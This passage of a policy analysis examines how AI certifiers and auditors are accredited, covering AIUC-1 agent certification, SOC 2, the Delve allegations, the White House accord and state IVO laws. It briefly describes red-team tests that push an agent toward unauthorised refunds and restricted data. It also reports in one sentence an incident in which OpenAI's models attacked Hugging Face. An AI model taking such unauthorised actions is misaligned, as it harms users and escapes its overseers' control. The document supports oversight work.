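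ISO published this supplement, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB had already begun accrediting AI certifiers by then, including Schellman and Sensiba. If it had waited, early buyers would have had only unaccredited certificates. But a buyer whose certificate was issued before the supplement can reasonably ask whether ANAB has since assessed the certifier against it.

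More certifiers have been accredited since. The accounting firm Aprio gained its accreditation in July 2026, according to *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026). BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* says that BSI, the large British certifier, holds accreditations for the standard from ANAB, UKAS and RvA, the Dutch national accreditation body. One accreditation would be enough if mutual recognition worked perfectly, so BSI evidently expects some customers to prefer a national accreditation body they know.

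RvA has also given BSI a temporary accreditation to assess biometric AI systems under the EU AI Act, according to a notice alongside *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*. These assessments examine the AI system itself and are separate from ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Accreditation alone does not make BSI a notified body for them, and the Netherlands appeared to have no notifying authority in office to appoint one in June 2026.

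BSI also warned in its announcement of a "wild west" of unaccredited firms selling AI audits. BSI competes with those firms, so it has a commercial interest in giving this warning, but buyers do need to check whether a firm is accredited because accreditation is usually voluntary.

### AIUC-1: a certificate for the agent

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Fortune (2025) described its goal as building insurance, audits and certification for companies that use AI agents. According to Schellman, AIUC developed AIUC-1 with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, an American research non-profit. The consortium that advises on the standard had more than 60 security executives in February 2026 and now has more than 250.

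AIUC-1 has over 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Some cover the vendor's paperwork, such as a policy on who approves changes, and others cover what the agent can do. *Response to Consultation*, which AIUC sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, gives the example of an unauthorised refund. The vendor shows how it restricts the agent to approved tools, what transaction limits apply and what records it keeps. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its job. ISO/IEC 42001 did not require anyone to test the refund agent this way.

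Further tests check for harmful answers, invented facts, answers outside the agent's purpose and risks that the customer has defined. Schellman and Sensiba both say that the tests include thousands of simulated attacks, but neither gives an exact figure. The number alone doesn't show how thorough the testing is, since a thousand rewordings of one attack could reveal less than ten different attacks would. Schellman adds that the scenarios come from real incidents and that AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, though this doesn't establish how well the tests predict an agent's behaviour.

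An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, holds one. The legal AI company Harvey and the coding companies Cursor and Lovable also hold certificates, according to an announcement by the accounting firm KPMG, which has had one of its own AI systems certified. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine, which sells software for finance departments, received its certificate in November.

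Two certified agents can have different safeguards because some controls are optional. AIUC's response to the FSB lists the optional controls as including mechanisms for human intervention and the detection and review of high-risk outputs. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplemental control, so one certified agent might ask a manager before paying a refund while another pays immediately. This flexibility is reasonable because an agent that only searches documents may not need an approval step. But a buyer could easily assume that staff can stop any certified agent.

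Vendors can also meet some controls by producing a document. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists controls on cyber-attacks and catastrophic misuse that call for the vendor to "implement or document" guardrails. The security executive Lenny Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documentation alone can meet requirements in the safety and society areas. Sensiba emphasises that an auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. These descriptions can both be right because the evidence differs by control, but a buyer cannot tell from the certificate which controls the vendor met with a document.

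AIUC is more careful than some of its partners about what a certificate means. It told the FSB that neither certification nor any other assurance should imply a guarantee of safety. It also wrote that a vendor's certificates do not show that a bank has configured a particular system properly. When the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that its public registry would include AIUC-1, it described certified providers as having "demonstrated safe, secure, and reliable AI agents". A certificate shows only that an agent met AIUC's criteria in the configuration examined.

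### Who does what for AIUC-1

AIUC's own account of the roles matches Schellman's, and adds that AIUC reviews the assessment materials before it issues a certificate.

The auditors' pages are consistent with this, though their headings can mislead. BSI advertises "AIUC Agentic AI Certification" but performs only the audit it calls the Operational Controls Audit. Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind also audit for AIUC-1. Sensiba (2026) announced on 4 November that its provisional approval had become full approval.

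AIUC also helps vendors prepare. According to a description of the process published by both the Cloud Security Alliance and Schellman, AIUC's team first carries out a gap assessment with the vendor, then works with the vendor to address the gaps. Most organisations complete the whole process in four to eight weeks. Sensiba says its auditors also work with clients throughout to gather evidence and identify gaps.

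This help is useful to a small vendor that has never been audited, but it also means that AIUC may have a stake in the agent it is about to judge. A tester who has spent three weeks helping a vendor fix its agent will find it hard to fail that agent in the fourth week.

### Testing AIUC-1 against the international rules

ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, allows several of the combinations of roles that critics of AIUC dislike. A certifier may own the scheme it applies and test products with its own staff. It may also use outside auditors if it checks their competence and takes responsibility for relying on their work. AIUC's central role in AIUC-1 would not by itself disqualify it under the standard.

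Someone who took no part in the evaluation must make the certification decision, as with management-system certificates. AIUC could comply by keeping its testers out of the decision, and it may already do so. It says that it reviews the materials before issuing a certificate, but not who inside the company decides.

AIUC's preparatory help is a bigger problem. A certifier under ISO/IEC 17065 may not offer consultancy to its clients, and helping to design a product counts as consultancy. AIUC can tell a vendor that its agent revealed another customer's data and explain which control it failed. If an AIUC employee then redesigns the agent's permissions so that it passes, AIUC is certifying its own work. The published description of the process is too general to show how AIUC separates feedback from consultancy, so an accreditation body would want to see its instructions to staff and some client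 files.

An accreditation body would also ask about AIUC's commercial relationships. When KPMG obtained its AIUC-1 certificate, it joined the consortium that helps shape the standard, and AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship". If KPMG became an AIUC-1 auditor, AIUC would be approving the work of a firm that also bought its certificates. Venture investors in AIUC may hold shares in companies that apply for certification. ISO/IEC 17065 would require AIUC to identify such relationships and show how it controls the risk of bias, although neither situation proves bias and large certifiers have many relationships like these.

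AIUC would do much worse under ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, which forbids them from offering the kinds of service they accredit. AIUC certifies agents and also approves the firms that perform part of the certification, and it gains customers when those firms bring in clients. Even Social Accountability International, which owned the SA8000 factory standard, set up a separate organisation to accredit certifiers. AIUC could avoid much of this objection by describing its auditors as approved subcontractors, since it would then not be claiming to be an accreditation body.

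An outside accreditation body could assess AIUC-1 in two ways. In the first, a body such as ANAB could assess AIUC as a product certifier, watch its tests and examine its decisions. The existing rules allow this, since ISO notes that certifiers can build ISO/IEC 42006 into schemes for AI products under ISO/IEC 17065. This would probably be the quicker way, because AIUC could keep its present structure if it separated advice from certification and evaluation from decisions.

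Alternatively, AIUC could keep only the standard and let accredited independent certifiers test agents and issue certificates. Private scheme owners in other industries do something close to this. For example, the Aluminium Stewardship Initiative says it approves the auditors for its aluminium certification programme itself but bases its requirements for them on recognised accreditation.

AIUC has a conflict of interest because it both promotes the certificate and decides when to refuse it. Independent certifiers would remove that conflict, but they would compete for clients, and a vendor with a weak agent could look for the most lenient tester. At present vendors can choose their auditor but all have the same tester, which gives AIUC-1 an advantage over most of the certification markets described earlier. Accrediting AIUC itself would preserve that advantage and looks like the better first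 step.

Keeping a single tester has its own risk. AIUC warned the FSB that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests miss some kind of attack, every AIUC-1 certificate has the same gap.

### What insurance adds

AIUC sells insurance as well as certificates, but its statement of interest to the FSB mentions only a commercial interest in outside assurance. The insurance and certificates are connected. *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a promotional newsletter, describes insurance underwriting tied to audit results. In Deploy Securely's podcast *Insuring AI in an agentic future*, the head of AIUC's standard discussed how the standard drives the insurance rate.

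AIUC's founders argue that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if an agent they certified caused claims. Zack Korman, a critic whom Zeltser cites, argues that combining these businesses creates conflicts of interest at every step. Who is right depends largely on how much of the loss AIUC bears. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's policies, plus a contingent commission, and does not carry the full risk itself. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it is not neutral, but the arrangement it describes is common in insurance.

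Suppose a vendor pays AIUC $20,000 for certification and buys a policy for $50,000. Claims would average $20,000 a year for a sound agent and $90,000 for a weak one. The insurer would pay AIUC a 15% commission, plus another 5% if claims are low. AIUC's income, before the cost of its own work, would be as follows.

| Who bears the losses | Sound agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC bears all of them | $50,000 | −$20,000 |
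| The partner insurer bears them, and AIUC earns commission | $30,000 | $27,500 |

If AIUC bore the losses, it would want to refuse the weak agent. If it earned a commission instead, it would make only $2,500 less from the weak agent than from the sound one, and it would lose $27,500 by refusing the weak one. AIUC has a further reason to be careful, because the partner insurer would eventually notice the claims and might end the arrangement. But noticing them could take years in a field with few past claims.

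A certified vendor may also choose not to buy insurance, and then AIUC loses nothing directly when the agent fails. An insurer cares about harm that leads to a claim, but a person whom an agent treats unfairly may never learn of it, so neither the vendor nor its insurer pays.

Insurance therefore gives AIUC some reason to certify accurately, but probably less than its founders suggest. Their argument would be much more convincing if AIUC published what share of certified agents it helps to insure and how much of the losses it bears. Until it does, a buyer should treat the insurance as a benefit separate from the certificate, and ask whether the policy would pay the buyer or only protect the vendor.

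### Speed, scope and the choice of auditor

AIUC's best defence is that its slower rivals do not offer what buyers of agents want. ISO took 19 months after publishing ISO/IEC 42001 to finish the rules for its certifiers. AIUC launched in July 2025, had an approved auditor by the following February and updates its standard every quarter. If it had waited for a fully accredited scheme, customers of the vendors it has certified might have relied on ISO/IEC 42001 or the vendors' own tests. An imperfect outside test now can be more useful than a better one in three years if the agent already handles client data.

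However, rapid updates make certificates hard to compare if they omit the version of the standard, because two vendors certified six months apart may have met different requirements. AIUC seems aware of this problem, because it recommended to the FSB that a record of assurance include the version of the criteria.

Zeltser's main criticism concerns scope. He writes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as an agent and which one to certify. The vendor can also influence which tools, data flows and uses the certificate covers. A company with five agents could certify the one that answers simple questions and put the badge on a website that sells all five. The process description suggests that companies typically start with their highest-risk agents, but a vendor that expects its riskiest agent to fail has a reason to start with a different one.

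In its response to the FSB, AIUC proposes a definition of an agent and separately defines the larger system around it, including tools, permissions and human oversight. It also lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, such as a different model, new tools, higher transaction limits or a new group of customers. AIUC could print the assessed configuration on each certificate and, after any of these changes, suspend the certificate until it had repeated the relevant tests. With quarterly testing alone, a vendor could use an untested model for up to three months.

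The choice of auditor matters less than the choice of certifier would, because AIUC tests the agent whichever firm the vendor hires. But a lenient auditor could still accept a weak policy, overlook missing logs or read the code too quickly, and an attack on the finished agent may not reveal these faults. AIUC could reduce auditors' temptation to be lenient by assigning them to vendors or by repeating a random sample of their work, as the researchers did in Gujarat. With fewer than ten audit firms, random checks would be easier to start with than random assignment.

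### SOC 2: accountants who check accountants

A SOC 2 report can cover controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, according to a comment letter published by the CPPA, California's privacy regulator. Every report covers security, and the company chooses which of the others to add. A Type 1 report gives an accountant's opinion on whether the company's controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

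For an agent that reads clients' accounts, a good SOC 2 Type 2 report can show whether the vendor removed former employees' access and whether someone approved changes to the code. These controls matter because a thief with an old password could get into the accounts without tricking the agent. But an accountant can give a favourable opinion without testing how the agent responds to hostile instructions.

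American states license accountants and accounting firms, and only a licensed firm may issue a SOC 2 report, which falls under the AICPA's attestation standards. A state board can discipline the firm or take away its licence. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board writes those standards, and AICPA (2026) announced proposed changes to them in February. A separate group maintains the SOC 2 criteria. A consultation on a proposed update to the criteria opened in October (Umesh, 2026) and runs until mid-January 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

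A firm that issues SOC 2 reports also undergoes peer review, normally every three years. Accountants from another firm examine its quality controls and a sample of its engagements, which must include at least one SOC 1 or SOC 2 engagement (SOC 1 covers controls that affect clients' financial statements). The reviewed firm chooses and pays its reviewer, but two firms may not review each other. A peer review committee decides whether to accept the review and can require the firm to correct any faults.

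Accountants who issue SOC 2 reports face a stronger penalty than accredited certifiers do, but weaker inspection. An accountant can lose the right to practise, while a certifier that loses its accreditation can usually go on selling certificates. However, accreditation bodies send their own assessors to inspect certifiers, and do so more often than SOC 2 accountants are inspected, and the PCAOB does not inspect SOC 2 work.

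Accountants have warned that promises of "fast and easy" SOC reports threaten the reports' credibility, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The journal also reports that the AICPA's Peer Review Board has since given reviewers guidance on the risks in SOC 2 engagements. The guidance should help reviewers recognise poor engagements, but only among those sampled for review.

### The allegations against Delve

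Many companies prepare for SOC 2 with software that collects evidence and drafts documents. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up selling such software, of producing false evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer also alleged that audit firms then approved the reports without doing the work, and that auditors presented as American were firms in India operating through American shell companies.

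According to Inc., Delve disputed the claims and said the similarities between reports came from standard industry templates. Inc. also reports that Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced they were moving to other platforms. In April, the start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve. Its chief executive cited a breakdown of trust, according to Hills, who described the allegations as serious but still contested. These departures do not prove that any report was false, because customers and investors can leave to protect their own reputations.

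Delve's explanation plausibly accounts for the similar wording, since two small software companies that use the same cloud provider could honestly describe their controls in nearly identical terms. An identical list of test results would be more suspicious, and a conclusion written before anyone examined the evidence would not be an audit. The dispute is therefore mainly about who did the tests and when, which a customer cannot tell from a finished report.

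If the allegations are true, peer review was badly suited to stopping the practice. A new accounting firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols in the programme. A firm that signed ten ready-made reports a week could issue about 780 in that time. A reviewer who read only one of them might find it neat and complete, and not notice that another client's file contained the same evidence. Comparing clients' files could reveal the duplication, and software could do this with little effort for every report that a firm issues.

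AIUC-1 carries the same risk wherever a document can satisfy a control. Software can write a convincing policy on catastrophic misuse in seconds, and a hurried auditor might accept it. AIUC's tests of the agent offer some protection, because the vendor cannot prepare the results in advance.

### The AICPA and AIUC join forces

The AICPA and AIUC announced a joint product on 19 October 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including its quarterly retests, according to Desai, whose firm, Schellman, sells both. The Journal of Accountancy describes it as a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

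Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense for a buyer, because SOC 2 covers the vendor's ordinary security and AIUC-1 covers the agent's behaviour. It could also save vendors money if one accounting firm gathers the evidence for both. BSI could not sign the SOC 2 part because it is not an accounting firm.

It is less clear how much of the accounting profession's oversight would extend to AIUC-1. A state board can discipline an accountant over a careless SOC 2 opinion, but it can't discipline AIUC, which has no accounting licence. If AIUC keeps its present role, it will still run the attacks and issue the certificate with no outside body checking how it does either. If an accounting firm's signed opinion covered AIUC-1 controls, peer reviewers could examine the firm's work on them, but not AIUC's work.

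The AICPA's name may nevertheless persuade customers that the accounting profession's protections cover the whole package. The partners promote it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The AICPA also gains if the product succeeds, because the product creates work for accountants, much as UKAS gains when more companies seek ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The AICPA could use the pilot to require an outside assessment of AIUC's testing before the full launch. AIUC would have a strong commercial reason to agree, and the AICPA will have less bargaining power once its members are selling the product.

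## Who may audit frontier AI developers in the United States

Most AI agents run on models from a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable systems. Until recently, American developers decided for themselves whether outsiders checked their work. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI's owner, SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for outside auditors. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

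*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

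Like an accountant in a SOC 2 examination, the outside auditor has to judge the company's controls but not whether the model is safe. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms similarly.

The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai points out. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree to a narrow scope and still keep its promise. Desai, whose firm would like to do these audits, wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent reviews of auditors' work. An established audit firm would find these rules easier to meet than a small research group would.

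*AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines the companies added in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

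The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the standards are due. That is reasonable if they spend January getting to know the company. But each company is setting its own standards, so the first audits may mostly show whether a developer follows its own rules. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which would make later audits easier to compare.

### The evaluators already at work

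For several years, developers have let outsiders test their models. METR, a non-profit that measures what frontier models can do, is one of the best-known evaluators. Government institutes, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute, also run tests by agreement with developers. None of these evaluators can force a developer to give it access.

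Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, summarise the difficulties outside evaluators face. Developers have limited evaluators' access to details of the models and sometimes given them very little time. They also largely control which questions evaluators examine and which results become public. An evaluator who objects can decline the work, but then knows even less about the model.

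Even an evaluator that charges no fee can depend on the developer. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR did the work with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Few non-profits could have paid for the credits themselves, and OpenAI could refuse to provide them next time. A model might also overlook faults that it shares with the one under investigation. Neither risk shows that METR's findings were wrong.

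In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" independent evaluators, who would work inside the companies with privileges similar to an employee's and see models before release. This could solve some of the access problem. An embedded evaluator could learn things that a visitor with a two-week deadline would probably miss, such as an engineer's explanation of why the team dropped a test, or the fact that a safeguard often fails in ordinary use.

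The evaluator would also share an office with people whose release a negative report could delay. Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA had similarly divided loyalties, though Boeing also paid their salaries. Embedded evaluators can have another employer, but they still need the developer's goodwill to stay.

Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as a partner for this work. The two companies had already announced a partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Accenture would therefore evaluate a developer whose product it earns money installing. The accord has no equivalent of the ISO/IEC 17065 rules on such relationships, so Anthropic could presumably count Accenture as its external auditor.

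There are already disagreements over what embedded evaluators may publish. Anthropic has said it will give these evaluators enough access to evaluate risks meaningfully, a promise that Kalkar and colleagues call vague. The promise would be much stronger if someone outside Anthropic could decide whether the access was enough.

### State and federal measures

Several states and members of Congress want government to approve the outside bodies that assess AI systems. They usually call a body licensed or designated in this way an independent verification organization (IVO). The main measures differ in whether they provide for approving auditors, require audits, or do both.

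| Measure | Status | Who approves the auditors | Audits required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | None |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | No authority named | Yearly from 2028, for large frontier developers |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Attorney General | None |
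| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | CAISI | Twice a year, for frontier models |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Department of Commerce | Twice a year, for very large frontier developers |

Illinois will therefore require audits but will not approve the auditors. A developer there could choose one of the IVOs that California will designate under its own law, which does not require audits. That would fill part of the gap in both laws, but neither state would require it.

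### What California's law does

In an announcement on the California State Senate website, the sponsor of SB 813 calls it the first such AI safety law in the nation, although Connecticut had enacted its smaller pilot in May. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for becoming an IVO. The first designations could come after that date, although some accounts treat it as the deadline for designating IVOs.

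An applicant may be an individual, a university, a non-profit or a company. It must submit its qualifications and the tests and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO must not depend on such a company for its operations or management.

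The company being assessed may still choose and pay the IVO. The law allows payment at "reasonable market rates" but forbids any fee that depends on the result. A developer therefore cannot offer a bonus for a favourable report, but an IVO could still be lenient in the hope of a second contract, which was the main problem with the auditors in Gujarat.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its status. These must cover false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity, failures to follow appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence or integrity. But the law does not require the agency to watch IVOs at work or re-examine their finished audits, so it may have to rely on complaints to learn of such failings. UKAS, by contrast, has a duty to monitor the bodies it accredits, although it was at fault in the Grenfell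 case.

Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding. The report need not include how many systems the IVO assessed or how many failed, so readers may be unable to tell whether it has ever failed a system.

A companion law, AB 1405, requires the agency to publish a register of AI auditors on its website by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters. CIO Dive reports that the register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Registration is separate from IVO status, so a buyer in 2029 may find auditors on the register who have never shown the state that they can assess AI risks.

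SB 813 lost much of its content before it passed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have created a state commission and provided for audits against an "advanced safety standard". Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its task of developing standards. The agency must now hold working groups to help identify standards that others have written. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

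### The other states

Connecticut's pilot lets the state select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. This is closer to an ordinary certification scheme than California's law is, because the state both approves the assessors and sets the standards they use. A pilot of that size would let officials read every report, which no state could do in a large market.

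Starting in 2028, Illinois requires large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit that covers their assessments of catastrophic risk. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developer, but the law names no authority to approve them. Presumably, a developer will hire a firm it considers competent, and any dispute about the firm's competence will come afterwards. An accounting firm that also earned large consulting fees from the developer would have trouble calling itself financially independent, but a firm that charged only for the audit probably would not.

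Developers release new models about every two months, so they would release about six between yearly audits and three between the twice-yearly assessments in the federal proposals. These gaps matter less when auditors examine how a company manages risk, because the procedures may stay the same from one model to the next. They would matter a great deal if a customer treated an audit as evidence about a model released months later.

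Virginia has only asked for a study. PRIA reports that a legislative commission had until 1 November 2026 to examine whether an IVO framework would be workable. The study, by researchers at Virginia State University, found that survey respondents considered IVOs most useful for high-risk AI, where harm would be severe or hard to reverse. Respondents rated a mixture of IVOs and other checks at least as highly as IVOs alone. These opinions can help legislators decide where to start, but they are not evidence that IVOs prevent harm.

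Ohio's bill would create a voluntary licence for IVOs that are independent of the AI industry and have rigorous methods for assessing their chosen risks. The attorney general could revoke a licence if an IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. The second ground is a good idea that other states could copy, since even an honest and careful evaluator can use a test that is no longer informative about current models.

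### The federal proposals

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have CAISI, part of the Department of Commerce, license IVOs to audit frontier models for catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill, would have the department license IVOs to verify that the largest developers are reducing such risks, and would ask CAISI to develop evaluation methods and standards. Under that bill, the government would write the standards and approve the auditors, and private firms would do the audits, much as notified bodies do in the EU.

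A single federal system would spare developers from having to satisfy several states' rules. But relying on one appointing authority is risky, because an administration that disliked audits could neglect the licensing office and leave the states with little to fall back on. The Great American draft would also override some state AI laws, so supporters of the Illinois audits have reason to ask whether the federal replacement would be running before the state law stopped.

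Anthropic has also given members of Congress a draft bill. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the bill would have government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model. The harm would have to reach at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A high threshold is defensible for a power as drastic as blocking a model, but the harm from an agent leaking every client file at an accounting firm would probably fall well below it, so buyers of agents can't count on this kind of audit to protect them.

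### Lawsuits and immunity

Developers may want an audit even where no law requires one, because it could help them in court. In California, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive. The clause applies even if the auditor is not an IVO, so the advantage depends on the standard rather than the auditor's official status. It also refers only to the audit having taken place, though a court would surely ask about the result.

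Connecticut offers verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This gives developers a reason to volunteer for verification and gives judges better evidence than a developer's own account. But if juries treat the certificate as proof of reasonable care, an injured person will have to show why the IVO was wrong, probably without having seen the evidence the IVO reviewed.

Under the Great American draft, IVOs themselves would be liable only for wilful misconduct. The Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in the PIP case, which would not have been enough to hold it liable under a rule like this. One argument for some protection is that a small evaluator could not survive a claim for a billion-dollar cyberattack and might refuse the work. A cap on damages or compulsory insurance would address that concern and still keep careless IVOs liable.

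### A design based on levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose a way to describe how thoroughly an auditor examined a developer. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, leads a non-profit that promotes such audits. The proposal covers misuse and unintended behaviour of AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as unhealthy dependence on chatbots. Auditors would use secure access to confidential information to check the developer's claims and compare its practices with relevant standards.

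Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels. They recommend the first as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as an early goal for the most advanced developers. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the developer. At the second, they look at the organisation more broadly, see more confidential material and rely less on what the company tells them. The upper two levels need methods that are not yet ready. At the fourth, verification would be continuous and would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditors.

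Like the evaluation levels in Common Criteria, these levels measure the depth of the examination, not the safety of the product, so a developer could do badly in a very thorough audit. In the PIP case, TÜV Rheinland's scheduled visits and reliance on the company's records would have earned a low level, and hospitals might have realised that nobody had looked for fraud.

Using the levels could also fix part of the White House accord with little effort. If each of the six companies published the level at which its auditor worked, outsiders could see whether the auditor had spent two weeks with selected documents or several months inside the company. Someone would still need to check the claim, because an auditor who wants more business has a reason to overstate the depth of its audit.

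That is the purpose of the accreditation programme in the same proposal. The programme endorses auditors for particular subjects, so a firm good at information security would not automatically qualify to judge biological risks. Developers do more of the choosing and paying of auditors under this proposal than under the next one, so it depends more on how strict its "auditor of auditors" is.

### A design with a separate fund

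Kalkar and colleagues focus on money and the division of powers. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and so have an interest in a larger market for evaluation, but their plan would take away evaluators' right to find their own clients.

A public or private designation body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs. It would approve each one for defined work only, so an IVO designated to assess AI tutors could not assess cyberattack capabilities. The body would not carry out evaluations itself. At first it would judge applicants' expertise and quality procedures, and it would add requirements about methods once researchers had validated some methods.

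A fund administrator, housed in the designation body but with its own governance, would collect compulsory fees from developers. IVOs would bid for each evaluation by submitting a plan of the questions, methods and evidence they needed. A committee would reject technically inadequate bids before comparing costs. It would rotate work among qualified IVOs or choose competitively. The developer could not pick its own IVO, but could object to one for a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications.

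The fund would pay the IVO as it completed stages of the work, whatever it found, with no bonus for a favourable report or for finding more faults. The IVO could not sell the developer help to fix the faults. The fund would hold a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the developers nor the original evaluators could block.

Disputes over access would go to an arbitrator whose decision was final. If evidence was still missing, the IVO could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, because a developer that withholds its worst test results should not pass on the basis of the others. Regulators and courts could see the full report when they needed to act, and the public would get a statement of the result, scope and limitations.

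The designation body would then review a few finished evaluations chosen at random, along with those that had the highest stakes or had drawn credible complaints. Reviewers would accept the work, accept it with corrections or call it materially deficient. An IVO whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated faults would receive no new assignments. Quality scores would affect which IVOs got work later.

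For example, a school might want to use an AI tutor built on a frontier model. The fund would assign an IVO with experience in both education and AI, and the model's developer would have to share relevant technical information with it. The school would learn how the tutor performed in classrooms but not the developer's trade secrets. The finding would apply only to that version of the tutor in that setting. By the same reasoning, an accounting firm would learn little from a good audit of Anthropic or OpenAI about a bookkeeping agent that another company had built on their models.

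The Gujarat experiment supports this plan's central ideas of assigned evaluators, pooled fees and random checks, but it is weaker support for the details. Gujarat assigned auditors at random to measure pollution, whereas a committee would have to decide who was best at an unfamiliar kind of evaluation. With only a handful of qualified IVOs, the committee's members would know all the bidders and could have favourites.

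The plan would also need a designation body, a fund, an arbitrator and bodies that certify individual evaluators, all of which either do not exist or have no authority for this work, as Kalkar and colleagues mostly acknowledge. A state could start with the parts that need the fewest people. California, for instance, could let developers keep hiring IVOs for now but charge a small compulsory fee on each contract to pay for random reviews.

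### Whether to license now or wait

In June, when SB 813 still included the commission, the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network (2026) supported that bill and AB 1405 as a durable framework for accountability. The main case for licensing is that customers can rarely tell a careful evaluator from a firm that has only recently bought testing software. A licence would at least let the state exclude firms with obvious conflicts of interest or no technical staff.

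The Business Software Alliance (2026) opposed SB 813. Its members include OpenAI and Microsoft, whose systems an IVO might assess, and the accounting firm EY, which could profit from assessing them. The alliance argued that California was approving auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit or what an audit should examine. Official approval could then favour the methods of whoever applied first.

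It also complained that the law sets few minimum qualifications. An applicant needs no particular record of past assessments, no accreditation and no independent validation of its methods. These complaints partly conflict with the first. If the methods are too immature to approve, few applicants could have a long record of using validated ones, and a state that required one might approve only large firms with experience in other kinds of audit.

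The alliance would rather build on international standards and existing accreditation. That would avoid duplicated effort where a suitable programme exists, and SB 813 already requires the agency to align its rules with such standards as far as practicable. But accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't show that a certifier's staff can determine whether a model will help someone attack a power grid.

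The alliance's argument about lawsuits is stronger. SB 813 does not specify who formally identifies a standard or how a court should decide which one applies. If having an audit is relevant in court, lawyers for an injured person may argue that not having one is relevant too, and companies may buy audits mainly to protect themselves. Under the law, failing to comply with a standard cannot by itself create liability, but the alliance wanted the same protection for companies that chose not to have an audit.

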